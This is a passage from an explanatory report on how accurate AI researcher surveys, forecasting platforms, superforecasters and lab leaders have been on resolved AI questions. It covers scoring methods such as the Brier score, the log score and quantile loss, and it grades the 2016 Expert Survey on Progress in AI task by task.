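# How accurate AI researcher surveys, forecasting platforms, superforecasters and lab leaders have been on AI questions that have resolved

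## The sources, the questions and what it means for a forecast to resolve

AI forecasting is the practice of putting dates, numbers or probabilities on future developments in artificial intelligence. The best-known forecasts are of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, will arrive. These forecasts differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median of 2050 for a panel of experts polled that spring. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said that AI able to replace all of a leading lab's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

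Nobody can check either date yet. But the same kinds of people have made many short-range forecasts about AI, such as the best score on a mathematics test by December or a company's revenue at the end of the year, and a good number of these now have known answers. So people deciding whose AGI date to believe look at who did well on those.

### Who makes the forecasts, and what they get for it

The largest regular survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. For the 2023 round, the organisers wrote to around 20,000 people who had published in six top AI venues, and 2,778 answered. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the survey takes about 15 minutes and pays about $50. The payment is meant to raise the response rate and does not depend on how carefully people answer. AI Impacts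 advises readers to treat the results as rough estimates.

The survey's headline date is the year in which the average of all respondents' probability curves reaches 50%, which can differ from the typical researcher's answer. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability (for example, 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090). The team fits a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averages the curves year by year. Taking the median of respondents' own 50% years would give a different number. A respondent who thinks the event is centuries away lowers the average in every year until then, but counts in the median only as one more late answer. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging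 involve judgement calls.

A recruited panel is smaller, and its organisers pick the members. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions, for four months. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed its four stages to reward both accurate predictions and written reasons that improved other people's predictions. The institute that ran the XPT has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025. LEAP surveys its experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month, using questions precise enough to determine later who was right. Panelists put more thought into their answers than people taking a fifteen-minute survey, though perhaps not always much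 more. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) calls the forecasts he made as a LEAP panelist rushed.

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets let people forecast or trade at any time. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, anyone with an account can enter a probability and change it as news arrives. The site publishes a combined forecast that gives recent entries more weight, and it awards points for accuracy, with cash prizes in some tournaments. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. A trader who thinks the true chance is 40% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract and buys, which pushes the price up. Some markets use play money and reward accuracy mostly with standing among other users. Real-money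 markets pay for accuracy about as directly as possible, but they work badly for distant events, because money spent on a contract about 2040 earns nothing until then unless someone else wants to buy the contract sooner.

A few specialists forecast AI as their main work and publish under their own names. The best known belong to the AI Futures Project. The group's scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), drew on trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback. For their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues extended several trend lines, ran a simulation that they had filtered to fit the latest evidence, and then each made an overall judgement. Specialists who are right mainly gain reputation. They may also want to persuade their readers of something. The same update argues for an urgent pause or slowdown in the most advanced AI development, and short timelines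 support that argument. This is worth knowing, though it is no reason to think the forecast is wrong.

Finally, lab leaders make predictions in interviews and blog posts, often in a single sentence with no method or probability. They see models that the public hasn't seen and know what their companies plan to build next, an advantage that no outside panel has. They also have to attract investors, staff and customers. In *Reflections*, Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, recalls that the founders had no idea they would need "such a crazy amount of capital". An optimistic forecast helps raise capital as soon as it appears, and if it turns out wrong, the consequence is usually some embarrassment a year or two later.

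### What it takes to settle a question

A forecast resolves when someone compares it with what happened and gives a verdict. That verdict means little unless the forecast already had written criteria, a deadline, and a judge whom both sides would accept.

Benchmark scores come closest to meeting all of these. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which the website AI Digest asked people to forecast scores for the end of 2025. One of the benchmarks was OSWorld, a set of tasks that an AI carries out by operating a desktop computer. The question specifies a test and a date, so the judge only has to look up the best published result. But the recorded outcome for OSWorld later changed from 66.3% to 72.6%, which is enough to change which forecasters appear accurate.

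In a January 2025 essay, Altman wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they would "materially change the output of companies". Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves. Altman gave a deadline but didn't say how much change would count as material or who would judge it. Newport (2026), in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, argues that the forecast failed. Agents had become good at programming, he writes, but nothing comparable had arrived for other kinds of work, and one product spent fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades public predictions about AI, also marks the forecast as missed. Altman had written in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that agents capable of "real cognitive work" had already arrived, and he gave computer code as his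 example.

Newport and Altman largely agree on the facts, including that coding agents worked. They disagree about whether success in programming alone is enough to make the forecast correct, and Altman's original sentence doesn't settle that. "The first AI agents" suggests a low bar that a few software firms could clear, while "the output of companies" suggests a higher one. The word "may" adds to the ambiguity, because a forecast that something may happen isn't strictly wrong if it doesn't. "Missed" is a fair verdict on what most people took Altman to be promising, but it deserves less weight than a benchmark result because it depends on how his sentence is interpreted.

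A prediction can be hard to resolve even when it includes a number. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that in three to six months AI would be writing 90% of the code. In *2025 in AI predictions*, the blogger jessicata judged this false "in the relevant sense" and ruled out the number of lines as a measure. A commenter replied that lines were a natural way to measure an amount of code and probably what Amodei had meant. Amodei also didn't specify whether he meant Anthropic's code, that of large technology companies, or everyone's.

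Who judges a forecast also matters. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and published their reasoning. AI Forecast Ledger has two AI models check its verdicts blind. Where no measurement exists, organisers sometimes appoint a person or a group as the judge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes an XPT question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and LEAP's AGI question depends on whether more than half of the panel will agree that it does. This gives the question a definite answer, but participants have to forecast the opinion of Bostrom, or of one another, which may run ahead of the technology or lag behind it.

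Anyone grading informal predictions also has to choose which ones to include. The Ledger logs the "loudest" public forecasts. jessicata calls her collection a convenience sample and notes that people who make striking near-term predictions are more likely than others to expect impressive AI soon. Surveys, panels and platforms largely avoid this problem because their questions are set before anyone answers them.

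### Benchmarks, quantities and milestones

Most resolved questions about AI concern benchmark scores, compute and money, or capability milestones, but some fit none of these categories well. For instance, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also asks about public opinion.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, like an exam that different AI models can all take. Many forecasters have had to predict scores on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. A benchmark score is normally the percentage of tasks that a model gets right, so it can't go above 100. Scores start to rise more slowly well before that, because models solve the easy tasks first, leaving the hardest ones and any whose official answer is wrong.

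The arithmetic is easier to see in odds, the number of tasks solved for each task failed. Suppose that a model's odds double every six months. Starting from 3%, its score rises to 6, 11, 20, 33, 50, 67, 80, 89, 94 and then 97%. Each step doubles the odds, but the step from 50% to 67% adds seventeen points and the last adds three. Todd makes the same point about low scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the early scores will therefore guess too low for the middle years, and one who draws it through the middle scores will guess too high near the top. An error of five points is also a larger error in odds at 95% than at 50%.

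One widely used measure, the time horizon estimated by the evaluation group METR, has no ceiling. It is the length of task, in minutes or hours of human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. LEAP has asked when a model will complete eight-hour software tasks at an 80% success rate.

Questions about compute and money also involve quantities with no upper limit. Compute here means training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The money questions cover the cost of that training, what companies spend on data centres and chips, and what AI companies earn. These figures tend to grow exponentially, so it makes more sense to say that a forecast was off by a factor of two than by some number of billions. Large listed companies publish their spending in their accounts, but they seldom publish the compute used to train a particular model. Outsiders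 have to estimate it, so the outcome used to judge a forecast has its own margin of error. Revenue figures also depend on definitions. "Annualised revenue" usually means a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, which for a fast-growing company is far more than it took in over the past year.

Capability milestones ask whether, or when, AI will do a particular thing. A few are as precise as benchmark questions. For example, AI Forecast Ledger counts a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, only if an AI built before the contest reaches that year's gold cutoff under competition conditions. The 39 tasks in ESPAI, which include folding laundry and building a payment-processing website, are harder to judge. Grace and colleagues asked when each would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it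 chose to. A task can be feasible in that sense for years before any lab tries it. A public demonstration therefore proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one is little evidence that it isn't, and the exact date it became feasible is usually a matter of opinion.

### Why two forecasts of the same thing may not be comparable

Suppose a survey and a chief executive both predicted when AI would write good software, and one came closer. How much credit the closer forecast deserves depends partly on when each forecast was made, how far ahead it looked, the exact wording of the question, and the form of the answer.

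The date of a forecast matters because AI forecasters revise quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could take over all of a lab's software engineering moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. New results can also come out while a survey is open. In its spring 2026 round, which ran from April 20 to May 11, LEAP told panelists that the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, more than double that figure, so panelists who answered in the last few days could have known about it.

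A forecast's horizon is the time between the forecast and its deadline. A lab leader predicting the next six months has an easier task than an XPT participant predicting 2024 in 2022, and both have an easier task than anyone predicting when AGI will arrive. The resolved questions all have relatively short horizons. Of the XPT's 172 questions, 38 had known outcomes when the Forecasting Research Institute first scored them, and the next batch resolves in 2030.

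The wording of a question can change the forecast by decades. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when every occupation would become fully automatable. The two events sound nearly the same, but the combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues don't know why. They note that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that people asked about occupations had first worked through several specific jobs. Definitions can also vary within a single source. In the Forecasting Research Institute's article on LEAP, the main text defines AGI as requiring AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, while a footnote refers to beating the top human performance.

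The form of the answer affects forecasts even when the wording of the question stays fixed. ESPAI gives half of its respondents probabilities and asks for the years, and gives the other half years and asks for the probabilities. On the 2023 survey's question about all tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away for people who supplied years and 34 years away for those who supplied probabilities.

A forecast that names a single year can also be ambiguous, because the year may be the most likely one or the median. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 25% chance, 2028 15% and 2029 10%, and spreads the other half over the following decades, has 2027 as the most likely year and the end of 2029 as the median. If AGI arrived in 2029, this forecast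 would be two years early judged by its most likely year and correct judged by its median.

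## How forecasts in different forms are scored on one scale

Forecasts about AI come as probabilities, ranges of numbers and single years. To compare them, a grader usually works out the probability each source gave to what happened. If a source gave no probability, the grader can use only cruder measures.

### Yes-or-no questions

Suppose two people forecast whether an AI will pass a certain exam by December. A says 10%, B says 25%, and the AI passes. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A gets (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and B gets (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which is ln 0.10 = −2.30 for A and ln 0.25 = −1.39 for B. Here higher is better, and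 a perfect score is 0.

Both forecasters did badly, but B did better than A. Their log scores differ by 0.92, the logarithm of 2.5, because B gave the outcome 2.5 times the probability that A did. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) points out that such a gap measures the weight of evidence for one forecaster over the other. Someone who found A and B equally credible beforehand should now favour B by 2.5 to 1. Over several independent questions, the gaps add up and the ratios multiply, but questions about AI often aren't independent.

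The log and Brier scores differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. Under the log score, the 99.9% forecast scores 0.009 higher if the event happens and 2.3 lower if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, the extra penalty for being wrong is only about 0.02. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens has a log score of minus infinity, so Metaculus only accepts forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

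Under both rules, forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. If someone believes the chance is q but reports p, their expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest, and so best, when p = q. The expected log score also peaks at p = q. Statisticians call such rules proper. Some natural-looking rules aren't proper, such as scoring people by the probability they gave to the correct answer. Metaculus gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six. Under that rule, exaggerating improves the expected score, since reporting the true 17% earns 0.72 on average and reporting 5% earns 0.80.

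In March 2026, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the Brier Index, (1 − √Brier) × 100, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. Perfect foresight scores 100, and answering 50% to everything scores 50. They wrote that the index was proper, meaning that forecasters can expect to score best by reporting their true beliefs, but two readers showed them that it wasn't. On a single question, the index depends only on the distance between the forecast probability and the outcome, so anyone who thinks an event more likely than not does best by saying 100%. This incentive to exaggerate nearly vanishes by ten independent questions, so the mistake did little harm.

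Published Brier scores also use two different scales. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, for example, reports a 2024 study that scored forecasts from 0 to 2 by adding the squared errors for "yes" and "no". On that scale, A's 0.81 becomes 1.62.

### Numbers and ranges

For a quantity such as a company's revenue, the simplest measure is the distance between the forecaster's median and the outcome. If the median was $40 billion and the outcome was $70 billion, the forecast was too low by $30 billion, or by a factor of 1.75. This measure doesn't account for how sure the forecaster was.

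Suppose C's median is $40 billion, with a one-in-ten chance of less than $30 billion and a one-in-ten chance of more than $60 billion. D's median is $50 billion, and D's outer points are $20 billion and $100 billion. These points are quantiles: the outcome should fall below a 90% quantile nine times in ten. The quantile score, or pinball loss, charges for the distance between each quantile and the outcome, at a rate that depends on the side of the miss. For a quantile q at level τ and an outcome y, it is τ × (y − q) if the outcome is higher and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is lower. (*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) gives the same formula multiplied by two.)

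If revenue comes in at $70 billion, the penalties for C's three points are 4 + 15 + 9 = 28 and for D's are 5 + 10 + 3 = 18. If it comes in at $42 billion, C's total penalty is 4 and D's is 12. A narrow range therefore helps only when it is in the right place. The unequal penalty rates also give forecasters a reason to report what they believe. At the 90% point, a dollar too low adds nine times as much penalty as a dollar too high, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by putting that point where they think the outcome is nine times as likely to fall below as above.

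Averaging this loss over every quantile and doubling it gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Turning the forecast into a yes-or-no question at every possible value ("will revenue be at most $41 billion?") and adding up the Brier scores gives the same result. When a forecast is a single number, the CRPS is its distance from the outcome, so a grader can compare a chief executive's single number with a panel's full distribution. This treats the single number as a claim of complete certainty, which the forecaster may not have intended.

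A simpler check is interval coverage, the share of stated ranges that contained the true value. About 80% of a source's 80% intervals should contain it. But good coverage doesn't prove the intervals were useful. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a fluctuating series and compared three ways of producing 95% intervals, using 100,000 forecasts for each. All three covered the outcome about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest intervals on average was not the best, because its intervals shrank to a single point exactly when the series was least predictable. This flaw was visible in a score that penalizes both width and misses, but not in the coverage rate.

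A grader should convert benchmark percentages into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), before applying any of these measures. Doubling the odds, as in a rise from 2% to 4% or from 10% to 18%, then adds about 0.7.

The choice of scale can change which forecast scores better. Suppose a model scores 10% on a new benchmark, after E predicted 3% and F predicted 20%. E is closer in percentage points, with an error of 7 against 10, but F is closer in log-odds, with an error of 0.81 against 1.28. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) shows that the CRPS has the same weakness, because converting wind speeds into wind power can reverse a ranking. Differences in log score are unchanged by such conversions. Log-odds seem the better choice for AI benchmarks because progress looks steadier on that scale, but a grader should pick the scale before looking at the results. Very close to 100%,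 small changes in score produce large changes in log-odds. On a test of 100 tasks, going from 98 to 99 correct answers raises the log-odds by 0.7, and a single error in the answer key could account for that.

### Dates

When an ESPAI respondent has named three years for a milestone, each with a probability, a grader can score the forecast before the last of those years. A curve through the three points gives the respondent's probability that the milestone would have arrived by today, which the grader can score as an ordinary yes-or-no forecast.

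In the 2016 survey, researchers' median answers for when AI would write good Python code were 3 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for 50% and 20 years for 90%. Levermore (2023) graded the survey as of 5.5 years later and judged that this milestone had been reached. A straight line between the first two points gives a probability of 10 + 40 × (2.5/7), or about 24%, at that date, and a smooth curve gives much the same. Levermore instead rounded down to 10%, the last probability the researchers had stated. Rounding therefore worsens the Brier score for the same answers from 0.57 to 0.81.

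If the milestone had not arrived, rounding would have improved their score from 0.06 to 0.01. Rounding makes every source look more sceptical than it was, which worsens scores when AI moves fast and improves them when it moves slowly. Levermore acknowledges the problem and estimates that the grading shortcuts raised the survey's Brier score by 5 to 10%.

When a forecast gives only a single year instead of a probability curve, a grader can use the delay ratio, which is the time an event took to arrive divided by the time predicted. Suppose a founder says in January 2023 that something will take four years, and it happens in July 2025. The ratio is 2.5/4, or 0.63, and a ratio below 1 means the event came early. Another founder says in January 2025 that something will take six months, and it takes eighteen, so the ratio is 3. The second founder missed by less time, one year rather than a year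 and a half, but misjudged the pace far more.

An ordinary average of delay ratios can mislead. Ratios of 2 and 0.5 are equal errors in opposite directions, but their average is 1.25, which suggests a delay. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives the correct result, 1. Events that haven't happened yet have only a minimum ratio. If someone predicted three years and six have passed, the ratio is at least 2. If they predicted twenty years, it is at least 0.3, which reveals little about the forecast's accuracy. A grader who counts only events that have happened leaves out the slowest ones and makes AI progress look faster, relative to the forecasts, than it was. Brier scores avoid this because they also count milestones that haven't been reached.

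### When sources answered different questions

A forecaster who answers only easy questions will have an excellent average score. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), an analysis of seven AI models making forecasts, the choice of question accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores and the choice of model for 0.5%. Seven models are a small and probably uniform group, and people may differ more. Still, when sources have answered different questions, ranking them by raw average mostly reflects how hard their questions were.

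The cleanest remedy is to compare people only on questions they have all answered. Metaculus' peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. If a third person, C, had said 50% in the exam example, the peer scores would be −126 for A, +11 for B and +115 for C. Peer scores on a question always sum to zero. B scores slightly above zero despite having thought the event unlikely, because a peer score depends on how well the other forecasters did. To limit the advantage of answering late, Metaculus averages its scores over the life of a question. It also offers a "spot" version that compares everyone's forecasts at one moment.

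Errors on numeric questions also can't be averaged when they are in different units, such as dollars and FLOP. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) therefore divides each system's error by the typical error on the same question and takes the logarithm.

When sources share too few questions, a grader can try to adjust for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute does this on ForecastBench, its continuing comparison of AI models with human forecasters. The adjusted score is the Brier score minus the question's estimated difficulty, plus the average difficulty of all questions. If that average is 0.15, a score of 0.30 on a question of difficulty 0.35 becomes 0.10, and a score of 0.08 on a question of difficulty 0.02 becomes 0.21. Lower scores are better, so the first forecaster did better after the adjustment despite a much worse raw score.

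Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that ForecastBench measures a question's difficulty by the error of the market price where a market exists. For other questions, a statistical model estimates the forecasters' skill and the questions' difficulty together. If P shares questions with Q, and Q shares others with R, the model can compare P with R. The AI model GPT-4.5 had no questions in common with the superforecasters, who had answered in July 2024, so their comparison relied entirely on other AI models that linked them. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and has an interest in the matter, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that this is partly extrapolation. The objection is correct, and Bastani and colleagues had already listed the same limitation.

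*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested the adjustment on more than 420,000 forecasts. Subtracting the market's error is fair only if forecasters do equally well against the market on easy and hard questions. But when the market's Brier score rises by 1 unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.67, so the adjustment favors forecasters who answered harder questions. The correction turned out to be tiny for the superforecasters' questions. Adjustment is clearly better than nothing, but it needs a market price or a chain of shared questions, and a researcher surveyed in 2016 and a LEAP panelist in 2025 will usually have neither.

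Forecasts can also be compared with a baseline, which is a mechanical forecast that anyone could have made, such as "no change" or "the trend continues". A source has to beat the baseline to show skill. One common measure is 1 minus the ratio of the source's Brier score to the baseline's. On 57 market questions that Dominus examined, the superforecasters scored 0.0830. That is a 67% improvement on always saying 50%, which scores 0.25, and a 17% improvement on the market price, which scored 0.1003. The second figure is more informative because always saying 50% is easy to beat. "No change" is also easy to beat on an AI benchmark whose scores are climbing every few months, so continuing the trend is the fairer test there.

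### Lean, calibration and order

A single average score doesn't show what a source is good at. A source may consistently expect milestones too early or too late. It may also be well or poorly calibrated. If it is well calibrated, about 70% of the things it called 70% likely will happen. A source may also be good or bad at predicting which milestones come first, whatever overall pace it expects. In the table below, which uses invented data, two sources forecast how many years each of five milestones will take, with 80% ranges in brackets.

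| Milestone | Years it took | Source G | Source H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 (3–5) | 4 (1–12) |
| 2 | 3 | 6 (4–8) | 6 (2–15) |
| 3 | 4 | 8 (6–10) | 2 (1–6) |
| 4 | 6 | 12 (9–15) | 3 (1–5) |
| 5 | 8 | 16 (12–20) | 8 (3–20) |

G put the milestones in the right order, but each arrived in half the time G expected, and none of G's ranges contained the answer. H had no overall lean, since its delay ratios of 0.5, 0.5, 2, 2 and 1 balance out, and four of its five ranges contained the answer. But H got the order wrong in four of the ten possible pairs. G is therefore more useful for deciding which capability to prepare for first, and H for judging how fast the whole field is moving. If G's lean is stable, halving its forecast times would make it the better source for both purposes, but nobody can be sure in advance that a lean will last.

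Levermore tested two of these qualities. To check whether the 2016 survey's forecasts were systematically too early or too late, Levermore stretched or shrank all of its timelines by a constant factor and checked whether the Brier score improved. To test whether the survey put the milestones in the right order, Levermore randomly reassigned the forecasts among them, which worsened the score from 0.21 to 0.31. Levermore did this reassignment only once, so the size of the change is uncertain.

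Good calibration is easy to confuse with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If half of 100 questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but useless. Suppose a second forecaster says 90% on fifty of the questions, of which 35 resolve "yes", and 10% on the rest, of which 15 do. This forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones but is overconfident. Both forecasters have a Brier score of 0.25. If the second had said 70% and 30% instead, that score would have improved to 0.21.

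Statisticians can split a Brier score into a part for calibration and a part for discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Merkle and Hartman (2018) explain in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that the standard methods assume repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. But AI questions range from mathematics scores to company revenue, and most sources have answered only a few of each kind. The form of the question also matters. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests AI models on events in a simulated world, some models ranked high on yes-or-no questions and lower on numeric ones.

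## AI researcher surveys

In the first ESPAI survey, conducted in the summer of 2016, 352 AI researchers forecast when machines would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech, folding laundry and winning at the video game Angry Birds. Most of the forecast dates have now passed. AI Impacts has since asked new groups of researchers the same questions three times.

Some respondents gave the number of years until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. A task counts as feasible if a top lab could achieve it within a year. Graders wait for a public demonstration, which may come a year after the task becomes feasible, or much later if no lab is interested.

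### The score after six and a half years

Levermore graded the first kind of answer in February 2023. To allow for the year of work, Levermore compared what AI had publicly done by then with the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey. Levermore judged that AI had done ten of the tasks (90% range: 7 to 15), while the researchers' median answers implied about nine.

Their Brier score was 0.21. Levermore compares this with 0.25 for answering 50% every time and 0.33 for picking probabilities at random, but both are easy to beat when fewer than a third of the tasks were achieved. Someone who gave every task a 25% chance would have scored 0.22. So most of the researchers' accuracy came from judging the overall pace of progress.

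Levermore tested the pace by moving every date earlier or later, and the score got worse all four times (middle column below). (The post's summary gives 0.26 for the longest delay, and its body gives 0.27.) But Levermore's rounding exaggerates the differences. A task with a five-year median gets a 50% chance at the 5.5-year mark, and stretching that median to six years drops the chance to 10%. The right-hand column shows the same test on the same published medians, with probabilities taken from straight lines between the stated points, starting at zero in 2016 and staying level after the 90% point.

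| Every date moved | Levermore's Brier score | Score with straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Not moved | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 |

On this reading, the record up to 2023 can't show whether the researchers' forecasts were all 20% too early or all 20% too late. Only the forecasts moved 1.5 times sooner score clearly worse.

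The researchers also had some sense of which tasks would come first. They gave eight tasks at least an even chance of being done by the 5.5-year mark. AI had done four of those eight by then, and six of the other 24. Levermore's shuffle test overstates this skill, because its single random shuffle scored 0.31, while the average over all possible shuffles is 0.27.

Levermore called the verdicts "a little subjective" and invited readers to correct them. One debatable verdict was on whether AI could write a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade. Levermore marked this as not yet done in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), marked it as done in 2023, the year of the researchers' median forecast.

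### The tasks after ten years

The survey turned ten years old in August 2026, and 28 of the 32 tasks had medians of ten years or less. Alexander's grading gives a year for each task that AI had achieved by June 2023. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics by October 2026. This settles the question about new theorems and, since contest problems are easier, almost certainly the one about the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The table gives the 18 tasks with results clear enough to calculate a delay ratio.

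*This report's own tally of the 2016 tasks, December 2026. Where AI had not done a task by June 2023, the delay ratio is a minimum, and it holds even if AI has done the task since.*

| Task | Years expected (median) | Years taken | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 50 | 10 or less | 0.2 or less |
| Match the best Putnam competitors | 35 | 10 or less | 0.3 or less |
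| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Turn a video of a scene into one from a new angle | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Transcribe accented speech as well as a person | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Play poker at World Series level | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
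| Write a good high-school history essay | 7 | 7 | 1.0 |
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 4.5 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Sort lists much longer than those in its training | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Handle phone banking as well as a person | 6 | over 6.8 | over 1.1 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 5.5 | over 6.8 | over 1.2 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 5 | over 6.8 | over 1.3 |
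| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' training | 5 | over 6.8 | over 1.3 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 4 | over 6.8 | 1.7 or more |

Researchers expected progress on text, code, mathematics, speech and video to come later than it did. They expected progress on most games and on laundry to come sooner than it did. Levermore had noticed much the same split in early 2023. The survey's timing probably contributed. A few months earlier, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players. Game-playing programs were among the field's most admired work, and language models that could hold a conversation were still years off.

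The evidence that researchers predicted some milestones too early is weaker than the evidence that they predicted others too late, because the lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence that a task isn't feasible. Few labs have much reason to work on Angry Birds, which may have been feasible for years. Laundry is a fairer test, since many companies would like to sell a robot that folds it. Phone banking is a close call, because it was not yet overdue in June 2023 if we allow for the year that a lab has to build the system.

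The table omits fourteen tasks. Alexander found that AI had done none of them by June 2023. Three had medians between 2023 and 2025, nine had medians of exactly ten years, and the other two, decoding an unknown language from something like the Rosetta Stone and writing a bestselling novel, had medians of 20 and 30 years. AI has probably done some of these since. Services that translate, read text aloud and generate pop songs are widely sold, although a product can sell well without matching a professional in a blind comparison. The nine ten-year forecasts, which include assembling any Lego set and beating the fastest humans over five kilometres, wouldn't count as misses yet even if AI had done none of the tasks, because under Levermore's rule labs have until August 2027 to demonstrate something that was feasible in August 2026.

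AI has done at least 13 of the 32 tasks. Linear interpolation between the researchers' medians gives about 18 by the ten-year mark. If AI has done about five of the other 19 since mid-2023, which is plausible, the overall pace that researchers expected in 2016 has been about right for a decade, even though they expected some tasks too early and others too late.

The researchers' ranges were mostly accurate up to June 2023. All 11 tasks that AI had achieved by then were achieved between their 10% and 90% points, or right at the edge of that range. Angry Birds was the only task AI had not achieved by its 90% point, which was six years. Researchers gave each of nine tasks a 90% chance of being achieved by August 2026, so AI should have achieved about eight of them by that date. It had achieved four by 2023, and the other five are the last five rows of the table. Unless AI has since achieved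 most of those five, researchers were overconfident about the tasks they thought easiest. Among the tasks they thought hardest, AI reached the Putnam standard before their 10% point of 15 years.

*Forecasting AI Progress*, a separate 2019 survey of a similar group of researchers by Zhang and colleagues, adds little to this record. Its near-term milestones also included a machine-written bestselling novel, which is awkward to resolve because sales depend on publicity and on what buyers think of machine-written fiction, as well as on the writing.

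### The 2022, 2023 and 2024 waves

AI Impacts repeated the 32 questions in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents who had published at the same two conferences as the 2016 group. About 6% of them had taken part before. When Alexander graded the forecasts a year later, he found that AI had achieved nine tasks sooner than the new median forecasts and none on time or late. For eight of the nine, researchers had thought there was less than a 10% chance of success that early. The count may be 11, because Alexander lists the new-angle video and speech transcription tasks as unmet in his table for the 2022 survey but dates them to 2021 and 2022 in the same article's table for the 2016 survey.

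Three of the nine tasks had been done before the survey began. An AI called Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but AI Impacts kept the poker question so that the list would stay the same. The median answer was still 2027, though a respondent could reasonably assume that nobody would ask about something already done, and so imagine a harder version of the task.

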